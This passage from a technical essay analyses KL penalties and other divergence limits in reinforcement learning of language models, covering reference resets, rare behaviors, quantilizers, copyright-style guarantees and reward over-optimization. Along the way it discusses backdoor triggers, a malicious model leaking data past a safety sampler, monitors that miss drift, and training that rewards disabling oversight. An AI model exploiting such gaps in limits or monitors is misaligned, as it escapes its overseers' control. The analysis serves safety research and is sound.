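which is the optimum of a single run with β/n. At β = 0.1, the one-in-a-million behavior worth 1 extra point reaches 2.2% in the first stage and 99.8% in the second. A monitor that measures KL from the current reference would show 3.8 nats at the end of the second stage, whereas the KL from the original model is 13.8 nats. Keeping the original model and scoring the same responses with it would reveal the difference.

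DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers used β = 0.001 and replaced the reference every 400 steps, so training had 26 stages. They explain that the policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. For R = 1, even a single stage has a ratio limit of e^1000, a number with 435 digits.

Resetting the reference may do more than weaken the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a schedule that keeps the original reference and lowers β to β/i in stage i. The two have the same optimum if every earlier stage converges. The schedule did better than a fixed β but worse than resets, which the paper attributes to resets keeping the policy near the region where the reward model was reliable in the previous stage. More training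 steps between resets also gave better results in a small model trained to summarize text. This is evidence that the final policy depends on the path of training as well as the optimum, though the stages may not have converged.

### Which recipes keep the penalty

Most RLHF implementations still keep the penalty, according to Lambert, but when the reward comes from checkable answers, some keep it and others drop it. Lambert's lecture and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, cover most of the recipes below.

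| Recipe | Penalty toward a reference | Reason or finding |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (2025) | none | not essential, and it held back growth in response length |
| Skywork-OR1 (2025) | none | the model stayed too close to the reference and accuracy stopped improving |
| GLM-5 (2026) | none | faster improvement |
| TMax (2026) | none | a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward |
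| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | β = 0.001, with resets | room to explore without losing stability |
| *Scaling Up RL* (2025) | kept, with resets | stability and varied outputs |
| Intuitor (2025) | kept | no external feedback to correct the model |

The survey also lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among the recipes that omit the penalty and still perform well. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and reported substantial gains, so the penalty doesn't prevent a model from learning to reason. According to Lambert, the Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither the penalty nor a reference policy.

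*Scaling Up RL* responds that the argument for removing the penalty often applies to models that start reinforcement learning straight from pretraining, where large changes are necessary. It found the penalty still useful for a model that had already learned from worked examples. But as training went on, the penalty came to dominate the loss and updates shrank, so the training method periodically reset both the reference and the optimizer's stored state. Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), keeps the penalty for a different reason, since it trains a model without any outside check on its responses.

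Work on agents that use tools has shifted attention back to the sampling policy, which generates the training data. TMax trains agents to work in a computer terminal, and its instabilities did not appear in tasks with fewer than five turns but grew in tasks with more than ten. Lambert, who worked on it, says the main problem in such long tasks is drift from the sampling policy, caused by stale data and numerical mismatch, rather than drift from the initial model. Training for GLM-5 and Kimi therefore masks tokens where the policy being trained and the sampling policy differ too much.

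The reasons in these reports concern accuracy, response length and stability, but dropping the penalty also affects safety. When the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, every policy that always answers correctly gets the same score without a penalty, including one whose correct programs all contain a security hole. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that a small penalty breaks this tie in favor of the policy closest to the reference. A developer who removes the penalty relies on the training process to reach a harmless solution.

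### Staying close to a trusted base

The safety argument for a fixed reference assumes that the base model behaves acceptably. A model trained to predict human text mostly writes what people would write, and people seldom try to disable the systems that oversee them. Reinforcement learning might favor disabling oversight if that raised the reward. A penalty on the new-weighted KL discourages the trained model from giving substantial probability to anything very unlikely under the base model.

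Cohen and colleagues accept this part of the argument and show that a TV limit would work worse. Under a TV limit, the optimal agent raises the probability only of actions that maximize its expected reward, whatever probability the base gave them. If the reward is flawed, those may be the actions the designers wanted to prevent. This holds even when the base is perfectly trustworthy.

The argument requires the reference model to make bad behavior extremely unlikely. At β = 0.1 and R = 1, keeping a behavior below 0.1% at the optimum requires a reference probability below about one in 22 million, if the reward favors the behavior by the full range. Ordinary testing can't establish a probability that low. A pretrained model also may not refuse dangerous requests, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero began reinforcement learning directly from one. In RLHF, the reference is more often a model that has already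 learned to follow instructions.

A policy can also stay close to the base without being close to people, even if the base was trained on human text. That training makes KL(people ‖ base) small, but safety requires KL(new ‖ people) to be small. KL doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so keeping the new policy close to the base doesn't guarantee this. In a minimal example from Cohen and colleagues, people never take a certain action, but the base takes it with probability 0.005 because its training data can't rule the action out. A new policy identical to the base then has zero KL from the base but infinite KL from people.

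They also prove a result about an idealized base that predicts people's actions by averaging over all programs consistent with the past, giving shorter programs more weight. For each such program, another makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, then predicts actions that maximize reward. If the second program is Δ bits longer, it has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. Past data can't reduce this relative weight, because both programs have made the same predictions. Once the event occurs, an agent can switch to near-maximal reward with a total KL divergence from the base of at most Δ bits, or about 0.7Δ nats, however long it then continues. This bound depends on how simple the event and the reward are, and it grows extremely slowly with more training data.

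Real language models don't average over all programs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. It still points to a plausible weakness. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor should leave some probability for behavior that people would never show, and an optimizer can amplify that probability. Cohen and colleagues propose a base that assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of people gives it, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Because this base understates how likely people are to take each action, a policy that stays close to it stays at least as close to people. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

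Their 2024 paper described all leading language models as trained with a KL penalty toward a purely predictive base. That is no longer true of Kimi or GLM-5, and after a reset the reference is a product of reinforcement learning. Nicolicioiu and colleagues argue that a model trained without a penalty typically stays close to its starting point anyway, because training begins there and rarely converges. Measuring the KL from the original model at the end of training would test that claim for the sampled prompts.

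## How far a rare behavior can move under a small divergence

A developer who measures the KL divergence between two policies usually wants to know something more specific, such as how often the new policy could comply with a dangerous request. If the developer also knows how often the old policy complied, the KL gives an upper bound on the new rate. For common behaviors, this bound is low enough to be useful. At 0.01 nats, a behavior that starts at 50% can't exceed about 57%. But a rare enough behavior can become more than a thousand times as common within the same 0.01 nats.

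### The ceiling on one event

Sort all possible responses into those that show the behavior and those that don't, and let p_old and p_new be the two policies' probabilities of showing it. The KL between these yes/no probabilities can't exceed the KL between the full distributions:

$$p_{\text{new}}\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}} + (1-p_{\text{new}})\ln\frac{1-p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})$$

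This is a case of the data-processing inequality, under which merging outcomes never increases a divergence. It follows from the chain rule, because the full KL equals the left-hand side plus the KL within each group of responses, weighted by how often the new policy produces that group, and a KL is never negative. An update can reach the ceiling exactly by multiplying the probability of every response that shows the behavior by one factor and the probability of every other response by another.

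For the old-weighted KL, p_old and p_new trade places in the formula. These are the ceilings for a behavior that starts at one in a million:

| KL on the prompt (nats) | Ceiling under new-weighted KL | Ceiling under old-weighted KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 | 76% | 99.995% |

The two columns differ because the two KLs average over different policies. When a behavior rises from one in a million to 0.16%, each response that shows it becomes about 1,600 times as likely, which is a log-ratio of 7.4 nats. In the new-weighted KL, this log-ratio has a weight of 0.16%, which is enough to reach the 0.01 limit. In the old-weighted KL, its weight is only one in a million, so it contributes practically nothing. Nearly all of the old-weighted KL comes from the other responses becoming slightly less likely, which adds −ln(1 − p_new), or about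 p_new when the behavior is still rare. That amount is the same whether the behavior started at one in a million, one in a trillion or zero. A limit of 0.01 nats on the old-weighted KL, the form and size that TRPO used, therefore lets a behavior that never occurred rise to 1%.

Even under the new-weighted KL, making a behavior rarer in the old policy only slightly lowers the probability it can reach, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the old probability. At 0.01 nats, a behavior that starts at one in a billion can reach 0.08%, and one that starts at one in a trillion can reach 0.05%. Cohen and colleagues point out that only an old probability of exactly zero rules the behavior out completely.

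The event formula also gives a tighter bound than Pinsker's inequality for long responses. For 4,096 tokens at 0.0001 nats each, Pinsker's inequality allows the probability of any behavior to rise by up to 45 percentage points. Under the event formula, a one-in-a-million behavior can reach a probability of at most 34% if the 0.0001 is an old-weighted KL, or 4% if it is a new-weighted KL.

### The same event under other divergences

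Two stricter divergences give more weight to large ratios. Write ρ(y) for the new policy's probability of response y divided by the old policy's. Chi-squared divergence and max-divergence are

$$\chi^2(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\rho] - 1 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[(\rho-1)^2\big], \qquad D_{\max}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old}) = \max_y\, \ln \rho(y)$$

If max-divergence is at most D, no single response becomes more than e^D times as likely, so no behavior, which is a set of responses, does either. For chi-squared, let ρ be the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. Then p_new − p_old equals the covariance, under the old policy, between ρ and an indicator that is 1 when the behavior occurs. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which are √χ² and √(p_old(1 − p_old)), so the behavior's probability can rise by at most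 √(χ² p_old(1 − p_old)).

The third column of the table is for the one-in-a-million behavior under a limit of D = 0.01. The last column uses a different limit for each divergence, as explained below.

| Divergence | Limit on p_new | Ceiling at D = 0.01 | Ceiling with matched limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | p_old + D | 1.0% | 10% |
| Old-weighted KL | about 1 − e^(−D) | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| New-weighted KL | from the event formula | 0.16% | 0.29% |
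| Chi-squared | p_old + √(D·p_old(1 − p_old)) | 0.010% | 0.020% |
| Max-divergence | p_old·e^D | 0.000101% | 0.00012% |

A limit of 0.01 allows a different amount of change under each divergence, so comparing them by the third column alone is unfair. The toxic-gas assistant's tenfold rise in compliance has a TV of only 0.009, but a chi-squared divergence of 0.081 and a max-divergence of 2.3. A max-divergence limit of 0.01 would prevent any response from becoming more than 1% likelier, so a model could learn very little.

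The last column therefore uses the smallest limits that permit an ordinary change a developer might want to allow. Suppose a model chooses between two equally good phrasings, and training moves the split from 50/50 to 60/40. The limits are then 0.1 for TV, 0.020 for either KL, 0.04 for chi-squared and 0.18 for max-divergence. With these limits, the order of the divergences stays the same, and the highest probability the rare behavior can reach is still more than 80,000 times higher under TV than under max-divergence. The choice of divergence matters far more for rare behaviors than for common ones.

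### Rare prompts

These ceilings apply to a single prompt whose divergence the developer knows, but usually the developer knows only an average over prompts. Suppose that one prompt in a million contains a trigger, and that on this prompt the new policy always shows a behavior that the old policy showed once in a million attempts. The KL divergence on that prompt is ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats, but it raises the average by only 0.000014 nats. An average of 0.01 nats would allow the same change on about 700 prompts per million, or 0.07% of traffic.

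A limit on the average KL does limit how common the behavior can become overall. The event formula also holds for pairs of prompts and responses, provided that the prompt distribution is the same before and after the update. If one response in a million across all traffic showed the behavior before the update, an average new-weighted KL of 0.01 nats keeps the overall share below 0.16%. This helps with harms that add up over many users, such as slightly wrong medical advice, but not when a single person can find the trigger and use it repeatedly.

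Averaging dilutes some divergences much more than others. The trigger is about one prompt in a million, and chi-squared on it is about a million, so the average over all prompts rises by about 1, more than any reasonable limit would allow. But a developer has to estimate that average from a sample. A sample of 10,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of containing the trigger, and without the trigger the estimate shows no change under any divergence.

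Li and colleagues prove in Proposition 3.10 that there is no function f for which the largest token-level KL is at most f(KL between whole responses) for every pair of policies. Their proof uses two policies that differ by 1 nat in a single context of probability p.

This example excludes only functions that shrink to zero along with the average. A function that always equals 1 would be consistent with it. The full statement follows if the divergence in that context is K/p instead of 1. The KL between whole responses is then K for every p, but the maximum grows without limit as p shrinks, so no finite f(K) can bound the maximum.

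### Whether a network can change on one input alone

The proof treats a policy as a table with a separate entry for each context, so one entry can change while the others stay fixed. A neural network instead uses the same parameters for every input, so an update made for one prompt changes the parameters used for all of them. One could object that the counterexample therefore cannot arise in practice, because a large change on a rare prompt would always affect common ones too.

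Policy churn in Atari agents shows that updates spread to states outside the batch, but networks can also behave very differently on narrow sets of inputs. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) shows that the language model Llama 3.1 70B, given the opening line of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, continues with the novel's exact text. The paper compares Llama with a small model trained only on openly licensed text. The KL between the two models' next-token distributions had a much heavier tail on excerpts from copyrighted books than on new story prompts of a similar kind. People can also create narrow behaviors deliberately through backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a chosen trigger (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025, *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*). These cases show that shared parameters don't rule out narrow changes in behavior, but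 experiments on safety behavior are needed to find out how often ordinary training produces such changes between one policy and the next.

To turn the objection into a proof, one would need an assumption about how fast the change can vary from prompt to prompt. Let D(x) be the divergence between the policies on prompt x, and suppose that for some constant L and some measure of distance between prompts,

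$$|D(x) - D(x')| \le L\cdot \mathrm{dist}(x,x')$$

If the divergence reaches a maximum M at some prompt x*, it is at least M/2 on every prompt within a distance of M/(2L). Let μ be the share of the developer's prompts that lie in this neighborhood. The average K is then at least μM/2, so

$$M \le \frac{2K}{\mu}$$

If the average divergence is 0.01 nats and the neighborhood holds 1% of prompts, the maximum divergence is at most 2 nats. If the neighborhood holds one prompt in a million, the bound rises to 20,000 nats. The proof therefore requires that the change vary smoothly across prompts and that every dangerous prompt have enough ordinary prompts close to it. A request in a language missing from the developer's prompts may have no close neighbors.

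The smoothness condition is also hard to verify. It has to hold between every pair of prompts, so measurements on sampled prompts can suggest a value of L but can't establish it. Useful training may have to violate the condition. "How do I make chlorine gas?" and "How do I avoid making chlorine gas?" differ by a few letters, and an update that teaches an assistant to refuse one and answer the other must change its behavior sharply between them. A distance based on meaning would put the two questions further apart, but the developer would have to show that the network's behavior varies smoothly with that distance.

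Sharing parameters limits how much behavior can change on a rare prompt only when the policy has few parameters compared with the number of different situations it has to handle. Suppose that the change in some output on each prompt is a linear function of the changes in d parameters. The squared change on any prompt is then at most some multiple of the average squared change. Statisticians call this multiple the prompt's leverage, and its average over prompts is at most d. For the six-parameter policy that balanced a pole on a cart, behavior in a typical state therefore can't change much more than it does on average. For a language model with billions of parameters, a limit of this size excludes nothing. The squared change on a prompt can never exceed the average divided by the prompt's share of all prompts, which for a one-in-a-million prompt is a million times the average.

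### Quantilizers

Limiting the probability ratio itself, on every prompt, avoids the problems with both rare outputs and rare inputs. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) builds such a limit into how an agent chooses actions. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the design. A q-quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility under the designers' imperfect scoring rule, then picks at random from the top share q of the base distribution.

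Each action in that top share becomes 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, and every other action gets probability zero (apart from ties at the cutoff). So no harm can become more than 1/q times as likely, including harms nobody thought to list. The expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01.

Quantilizers have the highest expected utility of any rule with this guarantee. Suppose only one action has a cost. Keeping the expected cost to at most 1/q times the base's then requires that the action become at most 1/q times as likely. Any action could be the costly one, so this cap applies to every action. Expected utility under these caps is highest when the best action is raised to its cap, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which gives the quantilizer.

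The KL divergence from the base policy to a 0.1-quantilizer, weighted by the new policy's probabilities, is ln(10), or 2.3 nats. If a developer limited only this divergence to 2.3 nats, a one-in-a-million behavior could reach 20%. Under the quantilizer it can reach only 0.001%, because no behavior can become more than ten times as likely. A KL limit lets an optimizer change ordinary responses little and use almost all of the allowed divergence on one rare behavior, which matters most when a flawed reward favors that behavior.

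The cap applies equally to rare good actions. If the base finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 10,000, a 0.1-quantilizer finds it in at most one out of 1,000. Making the proof certain would take q = 0.0001, and then any harm could also become 10,000 times as likely. Under a tight ratio limit, a developer therefore can't make a model regularly do things its predecessor almost never did. Lower values of q also take more computation. A simple approximation is to choose the best of n samples, which makes no set of responses more than n times as likely but requires generating n responses for each answer.

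The guarantee is relative to the base, so its value depends on how safe the base is. *when to use quantilization* gives a reason to trust a human base. A teacher may forget to penalize some failures but should remember the mistakes that teachers often make, so the failures missing from the score would also be rare in the base. MIRI's announcement mentions that this can go wrong when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. The benefits and harms of the base might then roughly cancel, while a quantilizer could increase the harms tenfold without increasing the benefits as much.

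MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, because the probability ratios multiply. Suppose a programmer's assistant makes ten separate choices, each between two options that the base picks with equal probability, and one combination creates a security hole. The base produces that combination once in 1,024 projects. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 at each choice may double the probability of one option every time, and so produce the hole in every project. If it applied q = 0.5 once to whole projects instead, the hole would appear at most twice in 1,024. Ratios also multiply across a language model's tokens, so a factor of 1/0.99 per token becomes about 23,000 over 1,000 tokens.

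### Near access-freeness

Researchers on copyright have developed similar guarantees for generative models. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to show that a model trained on a copyrighted work C is unlikely to reproduce it. They compare the model with a "safe" model that trained without access to C. A model is k-near access-free (k-NAF) if, on every prompt and for every such work, its divergence from the corresponding safe model is at most k bits. With max-divergence, it follows that for any event E,

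$$p(E\,|\,x) \le 2^k\cdot \mathrm{safe}_C(E\,|\,x)$$

E might be the set of all texts substantially similar to C. A model that was not trained on a long passage is extremely unlikely to generate it by chance, so the probability remains tiny even when multiplied by 2^k.

Vyas and colleagues also prove a version for KL, which requires that the log-ratio between the two models stay within a fraction ε of its average on responses the model writes, except with probability δ. The event's probability is then at most 2^((1+ε)k) times its safe probability, plus δ. If the log-ratio stays within that range on 99.9% of responses, the bound allows any behavior on the remaining 0.1%. To protect against a one-in-a-million behavior, the developer would have to show that δ is around one in a million.

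The simplest construction splits the training data in two so that each copyrighted work appears in only one half, and trains a model on each half. The combined model gives each response the smaller of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that the total is 1. Suppose each model recites its own memorized work half the time and otherwise draws from a distribution that both have learned. Each memorized work has zero probability under the other model, so the combined model never recites either. Every other response is at most twice as likely as under either model alone. In general, the combined model makes a response at most 1/(1 − TV) times as likely as either model does, where TV is the total variation between the two models on that prompt.

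One proposed filter for an existing model draws a response from the model and accepts it only if the model's probability of giving that response is at most 2^k times the probability under each safe model. Otherwise it draws again. If a share ν of responses passes, the filter limits the probability of any event to 2^k/ν times its probability under each safe model. Each accepted response then takes 1/ν attempts on average, and the filter changes the model's output distribution by a total variation distance of at most 1 − ν.

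A developer could use the same filter with a tested old policy as the safe model and the new policy as the source of responses. With k = 3 and half of the responses to a prompt passing, no behavior on that prompt could become more than 16 times as likely, and the toxic-gas assistant would comply at most 1.6% of the time. The check runs on the prompt the user sent, so it doesn't matter how rare that prompt was in training. But the filter works well only while the policies remain close. If the typical response is 10 nats more likely under the new policy than under the old one, accepting half of the responses would allow a behavior to become about 44,000 times as likely.

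### What ratio limits cost

Kalai and colleagues extend the idea from copyright to any set of unsafe outputs, without needing to define the set. Their sampler combines several models, some of which may be malicious. With two models, each round draws a response from one of them at random and accepts it with a probability equal to the smaller of the two models' probabilities for that response, divided by their average. If the sampler accepts nothing in R rounds, it declines to answer, which happens with probability TV^R, where TV is the total variation distance between the models. Any behavior is then at most R times as likely as under the model that shows it less.

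Suppose the sampler is applied to an old and a new policy with a TV of 0.45 on some prompt, and R = 4. It abstains 4% of the time, and no behavior is more than four times as likely as under the old policy. But if the update raised the share of correct answers from 20% to 65%, making every correct response more likely and every wrong one less likely, the sampler gives a correct answer only about 35% of the time. Much of what the new policy learned is lost because the sampler mainly returns responses that both policies would produce.

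With models from different developers, abstention is the bigger problem. Two language models can give enormously different probabilities to the same long response, and Kalai and colleagues note that the overlap between models may shrink exponentially with the length of the output. If two safe models out of three overlap by 0.2, their bound on the chance of abstaining is 0.9^R. Getting this below 1% takes 44 rounds, which raises the limit on risk to 44 times the average risk of the two safest models. In a small test with image generation, one of three sources hid a credit card number in each image, so picking a source at random would have returned a tampered image a third of the time. The sampler returned no tampered images on 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. The test was easy because the malicious source always produced a single image that the ordinary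 sources would practically never generate.

Anchored decoding, the method of He and colleagues, gives a weaker guarantee but produces more useful text. For each token, it chooses the distribution closest to a risky model's while keeping the new-weighted KL from a safe model within a budget. Unused budget carries over to later tokens. If the prompt looks memorized, the method starts with a smaller budget, because most copying occurs near the beginning of a response. The KLs add up across tokens, so the whole response satisfies a KL version of near access-freeness on every prompt.

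One experiment paired Llama 3.1 70B with a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters. At settings that removed at least 75% of the difference in copying between the two, the pair got 53% of the factual claims in its biographies right, compared with 9% for the safe model alone. Its fluency was 4.0 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0, and generation was about 1.1 times slower than with the large model alone. The stricter guarantee, which limits max-divergence instead of KL, was also practical in this setting, with a better trade-off for fluency and a worse one for factual accuracy.

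These are good results for copyright, but the formal guarantee would be much weaker for refusals. A memorized passage is extremely unlikely under a safe model, whereas there are many ways to comply with a dangerous request, and a tested assistant may still do so once in a thousand attempts. The smallest budget in the experiments was 0.1 nats per token over 200 tokens, or 20 nats in total. If the safe model would write a particular 100-token passage with probability e^(−300), or 3 nats per token, the event formula limits the new probability to about 7%. But a behavior that starts at one in a million needs only 13.8 nats to become certain, so the same budget would not limit it at all.

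Each of these guarantees also covers only one response at a time. Aloni Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still let users extract training data word for word. In one construction, a fixed series of prompts recovers k bits of the data with each answer. In another, users need only a single prompt containing the ideas of the work, which copyright doesn't protect. Cohen adds that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings. Kalai and colleagues' sampler leaks at most log₂(R + 1) bits per response, or 2.3 bits at R = 4. A malicious model would therefore need at least 29 responses to leak the 67-bit card number from the image test, and a determined user could collect that many in an afternoon.

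## What optimizing a flawed reward does within a KL limit

The ceilings on rare behavior describe the worst policy within a KL limit, and most policies within the limit stay far below them. Suppose an update changes the log-probability of every response by an independent random amount, and the new-weighted KL is 0.01 nats. A typical response becomes about 14% more or less likely, and a behavior that started at one in a million stays close to that rate. An update with the same KL that targets only that behavior can raise it to 0.16%.

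Training resembles the second update more than the first, because it searches for policies with a higher reward. If the reward mistakenly favors a rare behavior, training tends to make that behavior more common. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that a very small but well-targeted change could alter a model's behavior substantially with little KL divergence, while other changes increase the divergence without affecting the reward. How much harm a KL limit allows therefore depends on the errors in the reward.

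### Reward over-optimization

Gao and colleagues studied these errors without human judges by treating the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They called these scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 pairs of responses that the large one had ranked. Then they optimized a language model against a small model's score, the proxy reward, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of n responses.

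The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. With d as the square root of the new-weighted KL from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Under the first formula, the gold reward returns to its starting value at four times the KL at which it peaked. Under the second, it returns at about 7.4 times that KL. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 10 nats. Reaching 10 nats took 60,000 samples per prompt.

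The KL at which the gold reward peaks varies with the reward model and the optimization method, so it isn't a generally safe amount. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the decline was milder, and reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. At any given KL, the penalized runs reached a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward, though Gao and colleagues warn this result may depend on their training settings.

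Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the second formula to results from methods that train a policy directly on human preferences, with GPT-4 judging quality. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic function of KL.

One cause is that a reward model becomes less accurate on responses unlike those it was trained on. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the responses produced during policy training by whether they contained any token that the reward model's training data did not support. The proxy ranked pairs of supported responses the same way as the gold model 75.9% of the time, but only 58.1% for unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported responses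 grew as training went on. Dai and colleagues therefore penalize only the unsupported tokens, whereas a KL penalty discourages movement in every direction, including toward responses that the reward model scores accurately.

### Why the gain grows with the square root of KL

The square root in these formulas has a simple explanation. Let K be the new-weighted KL, r̄ the old policy's average reward, and t any positive number. A standard inequality for KL then limits the rise in average reward:

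$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[r] - \bar r \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{1}{t}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[e^{t(r-\bar r)}\big]$$

If the old policy's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the last term is tσ²/2. Choosing the best t gives a limit of σ√(2K), which the KL-regularized optimum reaches. Mroueh and Nitsure show in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that a square-root limit holds whenever the reward's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

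The largest possible gain in average reward grows with the square root of the KL, so the first small amounts of KL allow the most gain per nat. At 0.01 nats the average can rise by 0.14 standard deviations, and a hundred times as much KL can raise it only ten times as far. If the true reward is normally distributed under the old policy, the same limit applies to its average in both directions. An update of 0.01 nats then can't lower that average by more than 0.14 standard deviations, however poorly the proxy tracks the true reward. This guarantee is useful, but it covers only the average, so rare outcomes can still be disastrous.

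The amount of preference data sets another limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, consider responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed, and a policy that learns about them only from M pairwise comparisons. If a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

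The second limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy has no information about any others. At best, it picks the highest of about 2pM normal draws, and the expected maximum grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. Even if every comparison were relevant to every prompt, 300,000 comparisons could support only about 13 nats of useful optimization, and ten times as much data would add 2.3 nats.

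Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to distinguish them well. With larger proxies and noise-free labels, the square root was more clearly the better fit. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so the law may not describe reinforcement learning as well. The law also sets an upper bound on the gain but does not predict the fall that Gao and colleagues saw.

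### Heavy-tailed rewards

The square-root limit depends on extreme rewards being very rare. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, as it does for financial returns. The average of e^{t(r−r̄)} is then infinite for every positive t, and the inequality no longer limits anything. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the old policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero, so no other argument could restore the limit.

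The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold x and raising the total probability of rewards above x to c/x, for some constant c, while leaving the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. Responses with rewards above x then add at least about c to the average reward. The KL is roughly c/x times the logarithm of the ratio of their new probability to their old one. For a heavy-tailed reward, that logarithm grows more slowly than x, so the KL approaches zero as x increases.

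For example, suppose that under the old policy the reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1, so that its average is 1.5. The new policy raises that probability to 10/x:

| Threshold x | Old probability | New probability | Rise in average reward | New-weighted KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 15 | 0.020 | 10⁶ |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.00029 | 10⁸ |
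| 10⁸ | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.0000001 | 15 | 0.0000038 | 10¹⁰ |

With a normally distributed reward of the same standard deviation, the same rise would take 150 nats.

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility isn't, policies with vanishing KL divergence from the old policy can earn an enormous proxy reward while their true utility stays at the old policy's level. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means only that optimization doesn't improve true utility. But the theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, so if the harm from an agent's actions is heavy-tailed under the old policy, a KL limit doesn't cap average harm either.

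If the reward has light tails, its average stays bounded for any finite KL and approaches the old average as the KL goes to zero. This holds however the errors relate to true utility. Kwa and colleagues need the two to be independent only for a more optimistic theorem, which shows that if true utility has no upper bound, the true utility of the KL-regularized optimum grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

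Independence is a strong assumption, and it is not enough for errors to average to zero at every level of quality. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, true utility is normally distributed, and the proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for mediocre ones. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then yields mostly mediocre responses whose scores were inflated by error, and average true utility ends up at its original level. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

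### Whether real rewards have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling, which has 7 billion parameters, and a smaller one with 1.4 billion. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores on random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are not much like what a language model writes.

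A search for token sequences that Starling overrates found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. The chat model would write it with probability e^(−1340). A policy that used it in 1% of responses would have a KL of 13.35 nats and an average reward only about 0.02 higher. This is strong evidence that this sequence isn't worth exploiting, but a better search might find one that is.

A sample of 16,000 responses can also easily miss rarer flaws, which can matter even when the reward's tails are light. Suppose ordinary rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a behavior found in one in a million responses gets a mistaken bonus. The sample has less than a 2% chance of containing that behavior. At β = 0.5, optimizing over ordinary responses alone uses 2 nats of KL divergence, and the behavior makes up about half of all responses at the optimum if it scores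 7.9 standard deviations above average. At β = 0.25, optimizing over ordinary responses uses 8 nats, and the behavior needs to score only 5.5 standard deviations above average to make up about half.

One practical objection to the heavy-tailed scenario is that a training algorithm learns from responses it has sampled, so it would have to come across extreme rewards before it could favor them. In the second row of the table, one in every 100,000 of the new policy's responses gets an extreme reward. A run of ten million responses would include about 100 of these, each with a reward above a million when the typical reward is below 2, and anyone who logged the highest rewards would notice. The objection is convincing for current training methods, but it would be weaker for a model that understood the reward well enough to work out which untried actions would score extremely well.

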